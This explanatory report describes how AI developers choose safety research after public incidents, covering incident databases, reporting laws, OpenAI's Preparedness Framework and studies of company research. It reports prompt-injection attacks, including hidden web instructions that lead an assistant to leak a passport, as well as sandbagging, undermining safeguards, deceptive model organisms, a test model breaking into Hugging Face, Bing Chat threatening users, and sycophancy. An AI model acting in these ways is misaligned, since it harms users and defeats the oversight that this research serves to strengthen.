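# How AI developers choose safety research topics after publicly reported incidents

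## What is a reported AI incident, and how does it reach a safety team?

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models. They also do safety research to gain general knowledge about why AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. When the public learns that a developer's system has harmed someone, the developer may fix the fault, add a protection, write a new test, start a line of research, or do nothing. Several companies have recently faced this choice after cases of harm to chatbot users in 2025 and intrusions by AI agents into other organisations' computers in 2026. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser.

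Companies publish little about how they choose safety research topics, so outsiders mostly have to infer it by comparing the record of harm with the research published afterwards. The people who keep that record do not fully agree on what counts as an incident.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The usual definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) bases them on the difference between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use (including deliberate misuse) or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's physical or mental health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities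 or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of those harms. Hazards include near misses, which are events that almost caused harm.

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a clear incident in which a machine translation turned a social media user's "good morning" into "attack them", and the mistake led to the user's arrest. An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, described in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), is an example of a hazard. Security testers hid malicious instructions in an email, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent read them and revealed sensitive data without the user's knowledge. The testers meant no harm, but a criminal could have done the same. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth,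 Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of near misses in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights and only outside circumstances prevented harm.

The AI Incident Database, which Paeth and co-editors maintain, counts near harm like that last case as an incident, whereas the OECD would classify it as a hazard.

The database's editors also exclude some cases of near harm. Under the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power belongs in the database. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its built-in safeguard worked as designed. A safety researcher might well want both cases, since the second is evidence about which safeguards work.

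### How the public catalogues work

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an explainer from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists three databases that try to capture public information on AI harms in general: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. A fourth project, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, reclassifies the AIID's cases and adds none of its own.

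The AIID's purpose comes from aviation, which keeps a shared archive of accidents and incidents. McGregor partly credited that archive for the industry's safety record, with deaths per passenger mile down 81-fold since 1970. He argued that AI companies kept repeating each other's mistakes because they had no such archive, and he described how different readers would use one. A product manager planning a recommender for children would find the case in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and would write requirements to prevent a repeat. An engineer working on a self-driving car would learn of a woman in China who was shamed for jaywalking after a camera system detected her picture on the side of a bus, and would add such images to the safety tests. Risk officers would check a planned feature against past failures. Researchers would track how often a kind of harm occurs, and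 could cite incidents to show that their work mattered, which is different from choosing the work because of the incidents.

Members of the public and experts submit sources to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide how to handle them. The editors distinguish the source (a "report") from the event (an "incident"), so twenty articles about one crash count as one incident. Atherton and McGregor explain that, to qualify, a case needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI.

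A finished entry has a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. It also names the system, the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system into use) and the harmed parties. One example title in the guide is about a law firm's bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated errors. The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true. By 2024, Paeth and colleagues had counted more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 reports.

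AIM works almost entirely by machine. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps as they stood in 2025:

1. A commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label among them decides the event's label.
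3. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, which the system picks by the rank of their outlets.
4. The software compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones on file and merges events that match.

The system adds articles to an event for four days. Later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a story that returns to the news months later can be counted twice.

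By early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards. Each entry gives a date, usually a country, a summary, the industries and people affected, the type of harm, and a machine-written reason for labelling it an incident or a hazard. AIM's coverage is very broad. Its hazards for 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. The AIID's editors would normally exclude both, since neither describes an event that caused or nearly caused harm. One AIM "incident" from the same day combines a UK test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, with real breaches in Canada that also seem to have their own entry. A raw count of AIM entries is therefore a poor measure of how many people AI systems have hurt.

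AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, and later became an open public resource. Anyone can submit a case through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and the project reviews submissions against its own criteria. Controversies qualify as well as harms, especially where secrecy about a system contributed to the backlash. The entries are more compact than the AIID's. A comparison in *Why We Need to Know More* lists fields for the year, country, sector and operator.

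The MIT tracker runs a language model over the AIID's raw reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, by Mylius (2025), who built the tool, described two passes. In the first, the model summarises the incident and assigns it to categories of risk and harm. In the second, it rates severity across ten kinds of harm. It is given only the structured facts for this second pass, because the commentary in news reports had led to errors. In spot-checks, about 20% of incidents still had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but advises users to treat trends as indicative only.

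All four catalogues rely on public sources, which leave out information that a safety team needs. Aviation records include flight data and the findings of expert investigators, while AI records rest mostly on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that these favour dramatic events reported in English. Ezell and colleagues add that public entries usually lack the agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A reader can learn that an agent leaked a file but not why. The developer often holds the missing evidence, so it matters a good deal how the developer learns of the incident.

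### How word reaches the developer

The press is the most visible route, and occasionally the newspaper is also the injured party. Ezell and colleagues give the example of The New York Times, which discovered that one of OpenAI's GPT models could reproduce many of the paper's copyrighted articles. Users also report incidents, either directly to the company or in public posts. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris described on social media an agent that had access to a user's computer and altered the system until the machine was unusable.

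Lawsuits bring more detail and more dispute. Families have sued over the suicides of people who confided in chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the families' central claim as a lack of adequate safeguards. The OECD's monitor for 1 December 2026 lists two further suits, one by parents in eight US states over Google's Gemini in schools and one by New Mexico over sexual images of children that xAI's chatbot Grok allegedly generated. The monitor labels both as incidents, although neither entry reports a court ruling.

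Outside security researchers tend to report hazards, because they look for weaknesses before criminals exploit them. Developers also have their own investigators who search for misuse. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, listed the resulting publications: a series from OpenAI dating back to February 2024, two reports by Anthropic in 2025, and one by Google in January 2025. Each developer controls both the search and the publication, so outsiders have little to check the figures against.

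Developers also warn each other. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they receive for evaluations, safeguards and safety research, among other purposes. This is the only route whose written terms name research as a use. However, the agreement is narrow and would not obviously cover a report that a chatbot had worsened a user's depression. The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements"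 but does not list them.

How developers handle a reported incident internally is harder to see. In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI did answer a survey question about its response to incidents, describing escalation thresholds, response leads, on-call staff, and coordination across its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. The answer covers containing an incident and revising the response plans, but the published part includes nothing about how an incident might change what the researchers study next.

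### What the law requires

Regulators are the remaining route, though here companies mostly send information to the state rather than receive it. The table follows Mengesha and colleagues' summary of the law as of May 2026. "Provider" is the EU's word for the company that supplies a system or model.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but not deployers | Serious incidents | The EU AI Office | No duty to publish |
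| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, once the high-risk rules apply | Serious incidents | National authorities | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control over a model | State authorities | No disclosure requirement |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A handful of frontier developers | The same kinds of event | State authorities | No disclosure requirement |

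As of December 2026, the New York duty has yet to begin. The European reports can trigger individual investigations, but they go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues also object that the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. They found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting, though China may be one. The Future of Life Institute cites 2023 Chinese rules that require generative AI providers to report unlawful content and user misuse to the authorities.

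The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets more detailed requirements for the companies that have signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Commitment 9, signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. Companies must submit their own report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The reports include the chain of events, the model's part in it, corrective actions and a root cause analysis (an inquiry into the underlying reasons for a failure).

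The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that the root cause analysis is already complete. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in longer deadlines, and the Code's staged reports partly address the concern. A more basic gap is the lack of guidance on method. Ezell and colleagues observed of the Code's third draft that the EU had not explained how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. Even a good analysis explains only one event, and the company can end its investigation there without studying the wider problem.

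*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the steps after a report as a separate design question. The rules above mostly leave those steps to the developer.

### Four possible responses

Suppose a travel company offers a booking assistant built on a developer's model. A customer asks it to reserve a hotel and uploads her passport. The hotel's web page contains hidden instructions for any AI reading it to send the guest's documents to an outside address. The assistant sends the passport, thieves use it to take out a loan in her name, and a newspaper runs the story.

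The developer could start by stripping hidden text from web pages before the model reads them. This is a fix, meaning a change that removes one observed fault, and it fails as soon as the thieves put their instructions in visible text. A safeguard is a standing protection around the model. Here it could be a monitor that holds any outgoing message with an identity document attached until the customer approves it. The monitor would also stop unforeseen tricks, provided they end in the same kind of message.

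An evaluation is a repeatable test. The developer might write three hundred booking tasks with planted instructions and run every new model through them before release. The result is the share of tasks in which the model follows the planted instructions. The developer can compare this share across models, but the test protects people only if someone acts on the result.

Safety researchers would study the general question of why a model treats text it merely reads as though the user had written it, and what training would prevent this in situations no one has tested. Ezell and colleagues cite such work on "instruction hierarchies", in which a model gives some sources of instructions priority over others. The answer would be useful to other companies and for tasks well beyond hotel bookings.

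A developer can fix a fault without fully explaining it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering, then fixed the problem by withdrawing the update. OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. How such combinations arise is a research question that the rollback did not answer.

Some of these responses are easier for outsiders to see than others. A company may describe a fix in a blog post or never disclose it. Developers often describe new safeguards and evaluations in a system card, the document they publish with a model to explain its tests and protections. Research leads to papers, and before those appear, a company may advertise jobs, form a team or fund outside academics on a stated topic. These signs are not conclusive, because a company can study a problem for a year and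 publish nothing, and a paper that comes out three months after an incident may report work that began long before it.

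## What decides which reported problems become research topics?

OpenAI publishes criteria for choosing the risks it prepares for. The criteria select possible catastrophes, so most of the harms in the incident databases would not meet them. Researchers can still take up a reported problem for other reasons, for example because it embarrasses the company, interests a regulator or makes the product worse.

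### The criteria that developers publish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause "severe harm". By this OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A group of the company's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures for every major release, if its risk meets five criteria:

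1. **Plausible.** Someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible scenario reaches the threshold above.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could achieve the same result, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

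In April 2025, three areas met all five: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself.

The booking assistant from the previous section sent a customer's passport to thieves. Such a theft is plausible and easy to test for, but one stolen identity is far below the severity threshold, and criminals were tricking people out of their documents long before 2021. Fake nude pictures of school pupils and invented citations in court filings would also fall below the severity threshold.

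A chatbot that deepens a user's depression is a harder case. If the same behaviour reached hundreds of millions of people, it might injure thousands. But the injuries would build up slowly, and the company could change the model once it noticed. The fifth criterion would probably exclude them, even if there were enough that most people would call the harm severe.

OpenAI applied this reasoning to persuasion, which it removed from the framework in the same revision. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations. It also said it was still studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional well-being. A harm removed from the framework can therefore still get research time, but OpenAI is no longer committed under the framework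 to testing for it before release and holding the model back until the safeguards are good enough.

The framework also has a list of "Research Categories", and this is as close as OpenAI comes to a published rule for choosing research topics. These are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. OpenAI named five in 2025:

- carrying out long tasks, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
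- sandbagging, which means performing differently in safety tests than in real use
- surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources without help
- undermining the safeguards placed on it
- helping someone create a nuclear or radiological threat

For each of the five, OpenAI promised to work out how the harm could happen, develop ways of measuring the capability, and share summaries where feasible. It did not tie any of them to a past incident. In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployment "an important source of information about existing risks", but adds that new risks may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred. This is reasonable, since a company should study engineered pandemics before the first one happens, but it means the number of recorded incidents has little influence on the list.

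Safety experts disagreed about the revision. Fortune (2025) reported that supporters liked its clearer risk categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. A danger nobody has imagined cannot meet the first criterion, because nobody can describe how it would cause harm. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had included a separate workstream for finding new categories of risk, the "unknown unknowns". Public incidents would be an obvious source for such work, since some involve failures that no one predicted.

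OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to two events. OpenAI had found that its coming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, for cyber capability. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI said that the changes were not solely a response to the breach (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Most of the announced changes were safeguards, but OpenAI also said that it would use more computing power to understand how its systems reason and act. In this case, a real incident seems to have raised the priority of a risk that OpenAI already tracked, without adding a new kind of harm to the framework.

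OpenAI does not seem to have published the updated framework by early December 2026, so the 2025 criteria remain the best public guide to how it selects risks. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. However, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical and linked to the April 2025 update. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, received the same rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections at each stage from research to public release.

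Other large developers have similar documents, partly because they borrow from each other. OpenAI took some of its criteria from Meta's framework and modelled its internal reports on those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In early 2025, Anthropic's policy had thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed its persuasion category, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's threshold also requires harm on a severe scale, so it would not cover a single manipulated user. Even so, the two companies reached nearly opposite decisions from much the same public evidence, which suggests that written criteria leave a lot to judgement.

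### What OpenAI learned from early misuse

OpenAI had earlier described a more direct link between events and research. In March 2022, eight months before it released ChatGPT, it published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which offered other developers advice based on its experience of selling access to language models. OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It had worried mainly about political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

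OpenAI also learned from experience that existing evaluations had gaps, and said it was developing new benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and classifiers (programs that sort text, for example into harmful and harmless). The benchmarks are evaluations, and a classifier becomes a safeguard once it filters what users see. So the post is good evidence that observed misuse changed OpenAI's tests and protections, but weaker evidence that it changed more general research.

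OpenAI concluded that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. A company that earns money from deployment has an interest in this conclusion, because it makes releasing a product look like part of the safety work. The claim may still be true, since researchers working only in a laboratory would probably not have made medical spam their top priority.

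The post also noted that basic safety research can make AI systems more commercially valuable. If so, a problem that annoys paying customers is more likely to become a research topic than one that affects only people who aren't customers.

### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at commercial motives more systematically in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They searched a large preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for papers published between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept 80 papers on "safe AI development", meaning work to build systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, and put each paper in the category that fitted it best. In the table, a "misaligned" model is one inclined to act in ways its developer does not intend.

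| Category | Aim of the research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
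| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency to acquire power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Get models to report their information and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find new kinds of AI that are safe by construction | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build misaligned models on purpose in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
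| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage that a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues left out research on reducing the risks of systems already in use. They counted only unlearning papers that concerned large-scale dangers, excluding those about personal privacy. A study of how chatbots affect lonely users would not appear in the table. The figures show how three developers divided their published work among possible catastrophes, but not how much they did about everyday harm.

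Some research also stays private. Results that make models safer can also make them more capable, and a company may not want to share them with rivals. A paper on defending against attacks may help attackers, so Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies do more work on robustness than the count reflects. Researchers also sometimes leave work unpublished because they don't want to put in the effort of writing a paper.

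To adjust for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues asked what a company would gain from each category, and considered three incentives.

The first incentive is reputation. A company with a good safety record should find it easier to attract customers and talented staff, and research can lower the chance of a damaging incident. Delaney and colleagues cite the launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat, when the chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. They argue that a more robust system would have avoided this. Reputation is also the incentive that a public incident affects most directly. But if several companies' agents cause an accident through their interactions, the public may not know which developer to blame, and each company has less reason to study the problem.

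Regulation is the second incentive, and it can encourage or discourage research. Several jurisdictions are considering rules that would require companies to explain automated decisions, which would reward progress in interpretability. But a company might worry that such progress would make strict rules practical and lead regulators to adopt them sooner. Laws that require safety evaluations give developers a reason to design the tests themselves. Developers know their own systems best, but they can also make the tests easy to pass.

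The third factor is whether the research also makes the product more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique. It also made chatbots much more helpful, which was probably the largest benefit for the companies. Research on power-seeking is less attractive to them, because restricting how a model pursues its goals may make it worse at tasks such as running a supply chain.

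Human feedback, the largest category, does well on all three counts because it makes chatbots more useful, less offensive and less likely to break rules on harmful content. Interpretability does less well. Most customers will never notice it, and Anthropic produced most of the papers, so Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain the number of papers better than general commercial incentives do. These are all qualitative judgements by outsiders, and a plausible motive may have played no part in the decision.

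### How the predictions turned out

Delaney and colleagues expected little growth in research on safety by design, multi-agent safety and model organisms. The term "model organisms" comes from biology, where researchers study mice when they cannot experiment on people. In a 2024 AI example, models trained to deceive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would avoid such work because it had little immediate economic value and could alarm the public or give regulators evidence for new rules.

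Developers have published more of it than this implied. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and collaborators trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked teams of investigators to discover it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models on bad advice in narrow fields and studied why the models then misbehaved in unrelated conversations. Two papers are not enough to calculate a share to compare with the earlier 1%, but they show that interest was no longer confined to Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for an exception, noting that Anthropic pioneered this research and might continue it against its commercial incentives.

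Multi-agent safety is harder to score. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that their count of zero was too low because their search missed related work that DeepMind had published. Google DeepMind has since continued this work. For example, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) discusses the risks of large networks of cooperating agents. That paper is mostly conceptual and does not establish that the field has become a priority.

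The study was more cautious about control, the last category in the table. It expected developers to take an interest if outside researchers showed that the approach worked, but speculated that companies might dislike the publicity, because using control techniques means admitting that their own models could have unwanted intentions. Seven months later, OpenAI openly listed safeguards against "a misaligned model", including close monitoring of its actions and limits on what it can access, so the fear of bad publicity was evidently not decisive.

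Delaney and colleagues also predicted that if models began to seek power, companies would have a more immediate reason to study the problem, and researchers would find the work easier because they would have real behaviour to examine. On this view, an incident can give companies more reason to start a study and make the study more likely to succeed.

### Staff convictions, measurement and competition

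Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis. They noted that all three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, but could not tell how those concerns would affect the choice of topics. They also suspected that profit would matter more as the financial stakes grew. Leaving values out simplifies the analysis, but it may explain why the prediction about model organisms was too pessimistic. A researcher who believes that deceptive AI could be catastrophic has a reason to study it before anyone has been hurt, even when the news is about some other harm.

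Ease of measurement also matters, and OpenAI has made it an explicit rule. The company's announcement of the 2025 framework described Tracked Categories as areas with mature evaluations. Cyberattacks suit this approach because a tester can check whether a model broke into a computer. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to measure because it may develop over months and look different in each person. A developer studying it must first decide what to count, and will have trouble separating the chatbot's effect from everything else in the user's life.

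Developers can also start research because a risk is hard to measure. Under OpenAI's framework, a capability that may lead to severe harm but lacks a rigorous test can become a Research Category, and the resulting work may later make it a Tracked Category. The framework has no such route for everyday harms, since better measurement would not make them severe enough. Research on those harms depends on another team choosing to do it.

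Competition pushes companies towards research that produces results soon. Delaney and colleagues expected developers to favour practical improvements in human feedback over speculative ideas such as "debate", in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. They thought techniques needing years of work would be less attractive to corporate decision-makers. For the same reason, companies would be less likely to work on a hard problem exposed by an incident, unless they could find a part of it that yields results quickly.

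Rivals can also affect how much protection a company thinks it needs. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer. This clause shows that OpenAI considers it legitimate to take other companies' actions into account in its safety decisions, but it is only indirect evidence about research because it covers safeguards.

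### How lawsuits can help and hinder research

Delaney and colleagues discuss liability (legal responsibility for harm) briefly under regulation, but it deserves separate treatment because it gives a company reasons both to research a problem and to avoid researching it. Lawsuits make harm expensive, so a company that expects more claims has a reason to find out why the harm occurs and how to prevent it. However, the research may produce documents that help the next claimant.

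A developer's lawyers might prefer that nobody study a possible danger in its product, or at least that few people write about it, because the findings could be used against the company in court. Delaney and colleagues write that a company that demonstrably knows how its product might be unsafe is more likely to lose a negligence case. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot sometimes encourages delusions, and writes up the result but has no good remedy yet. If a user comes to harm a year later and the family sues for negligence, their lawyers can use the study as evidence that the company could have foreseen the danger.

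Avoiding research also carries legal risk. Courts often consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew, and failing to investigate repeated complaints can look negligent. Meanwhile, the fault remains and can hurt more people. Fear of liability probably discourages early, exploratory work most, because such work can reveal a danger long before anyone knows how to fix it.

Delaney and colleagues wrote that companies may worry about model organisms, but they did not document a case. In the best-known allegation of this kind, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on harm to children in virtual reality. Meta rejected the accusation. Meta also develops AI models, but the testimony was not about those, and it does not establish that any developer has suppressed a study of its chatbot.

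Legal pressure can change how organizations use AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how Detroit's police announced more safeguards on their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and one successful lawsuit, while still defending the technology's benefits. However, the police were a deployer, and they changed their procedures without starting any research. Documented cases in which a lawsuit led a developer to begin a particular study are much harder to find. A company facing a claim would have little reason to publicize the connection.

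### Which incidents draw a response

Detroit was one of the few cases in which someone responsible for a system gave the public a substantive answer. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 4,743 related reports. The database's editors began tagging official responses in 2023, hoping companies would supply the technical details missing from news stories. They had tagged 163 reports, from only 48 incidents.

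Richards and colleagues found that only 5 of the 163 tagged reports were proactive, official statements from a developer or deployer. Many of the others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. Some quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator, in which the company often blamed someone else. For example, when a hospital's sepsis prediction system made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust the model themselves.

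The official statements included one from Microsoft about its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist and antisemitic messages within a day of its launch, and one from Google about historically inaccurate images produced by Gemini. The companies said they intended to learn and improve. According to Richards and colleagues, they did not explain what they were learning or what they would do differently. Either company may have studied its failure privately, so this finding about public accountability is only limited evidence about research.

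Richards and colleagues then looked for features that made a substantive response more likely. Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make one more likely. The developer and deployer were the same organisation in 45% of all incidents, but only 33% of those with a tagged response. This is weak evidence about how developers behave, because the difference amounts to about six incidents out of 48 and most of the tags came from people other than the company.

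Who is harmed may matter more. Microsoft responded with a blog post when Tay harmed users, but opened an official investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations have more power than individual users to demand a response. They call the evidence tentative, and the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that the type of victim explains Microsoft's responses.

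The law made a clearer difference. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, a company had harmed users with a system it both built and deployed. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, in some cases under existing trade or data protection law. The responses to the other four were mostly insubstantial, ranging from acknowledging the incident to temporarily removing a feature. If this pattern is general, developers will give most attention to harms that already fall under someone's legal authority, and will often be slower to address new kinds of harm.

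Developers also seem less likely to respond when users reach their models through another business. Richards and colleagues found no responses in cases where another business had deployed a large technology company's language model. One such case was an AI-generated sitcom that the streaming platform Twitch temporarily banned for transphobic and homophobic dialogue. When large companies deployed similar models themselves, as with Tay and Gemini, they did respond. A developer may therefore feel less pressure over a fault that appears under another company's brand, even if its own model caused it.

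An incident can anger the public and have a large effect on society without giving any particular company a reason to study it. In 2023, pupils at a high school in New Jersey circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Nobody could identify the developer of the tool, and the police had not recovered any images. The case still produced 21 tagged responses, including action by parents, the school, the police, state lawmakers and members of Congress. Most of the pressure was for new criminal laws.

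### What practitioners have described

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners who build AI products and surveyed 267. The teams they studied often learned about unfair treatment from customer complaints or bad publicity, because they had few ways of looking for it beforehand. They then had to fix individual failures without knowing how common the underlying problem was.

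Rakova, Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as media attention or the threat of regulation. Some were trying to anticipate problems, but this practice was still emerging.

Both studies predate ChatGPT and mostly concern fairness and responsible AI work in ordinary product teams, whose job is to keep a product acceptable. A researcher at Anthropic or Google DeepMind who studies deceptive models has a different job and may never see a customer complaint. The interviews are therefore a better guide to how companies choose fixes and safeguards than to how they choose long-term research.

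More recent accounts from inside the large developers tend to come from executives speaking after something has gone wrong. When OpenAI announced its new monitoring in August 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. OpenAI had tracked cyber capability as a category since at least April 2025, so in this case it had chosen the right subject but misjudged the particular model.

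## What did developers study after chatbot users came to harm?

Before the chatbot cases of 2025 became public, developers had published research on two of the behaviours at issue, flattery and emotional dependence. Afterwards, OpenAI added both to the tests it runs before releasing a model, and later offered money to outside researchers. There is less evidence that the cases led OpenAI to start new research of its own.

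### Research before the publicity

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic researchers studied it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), eighteen months before it publicly embarrassed OpenAI. They tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, and repeated users' mistakes.

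Sharma and colleagues also found a likely cause of sycophancy in the human feedback that developers use for training. In a large set of comparisons between two answers, people were more likely to choose an answer that agreed with the user's views. Such agreement was one of the best predictors of their choices among the features the team examined. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so a model trained to win their approval could learn to flatter them.

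Researchers studied emotional dependence separately. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released research on how people use ChatGPT for emotional support and company. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

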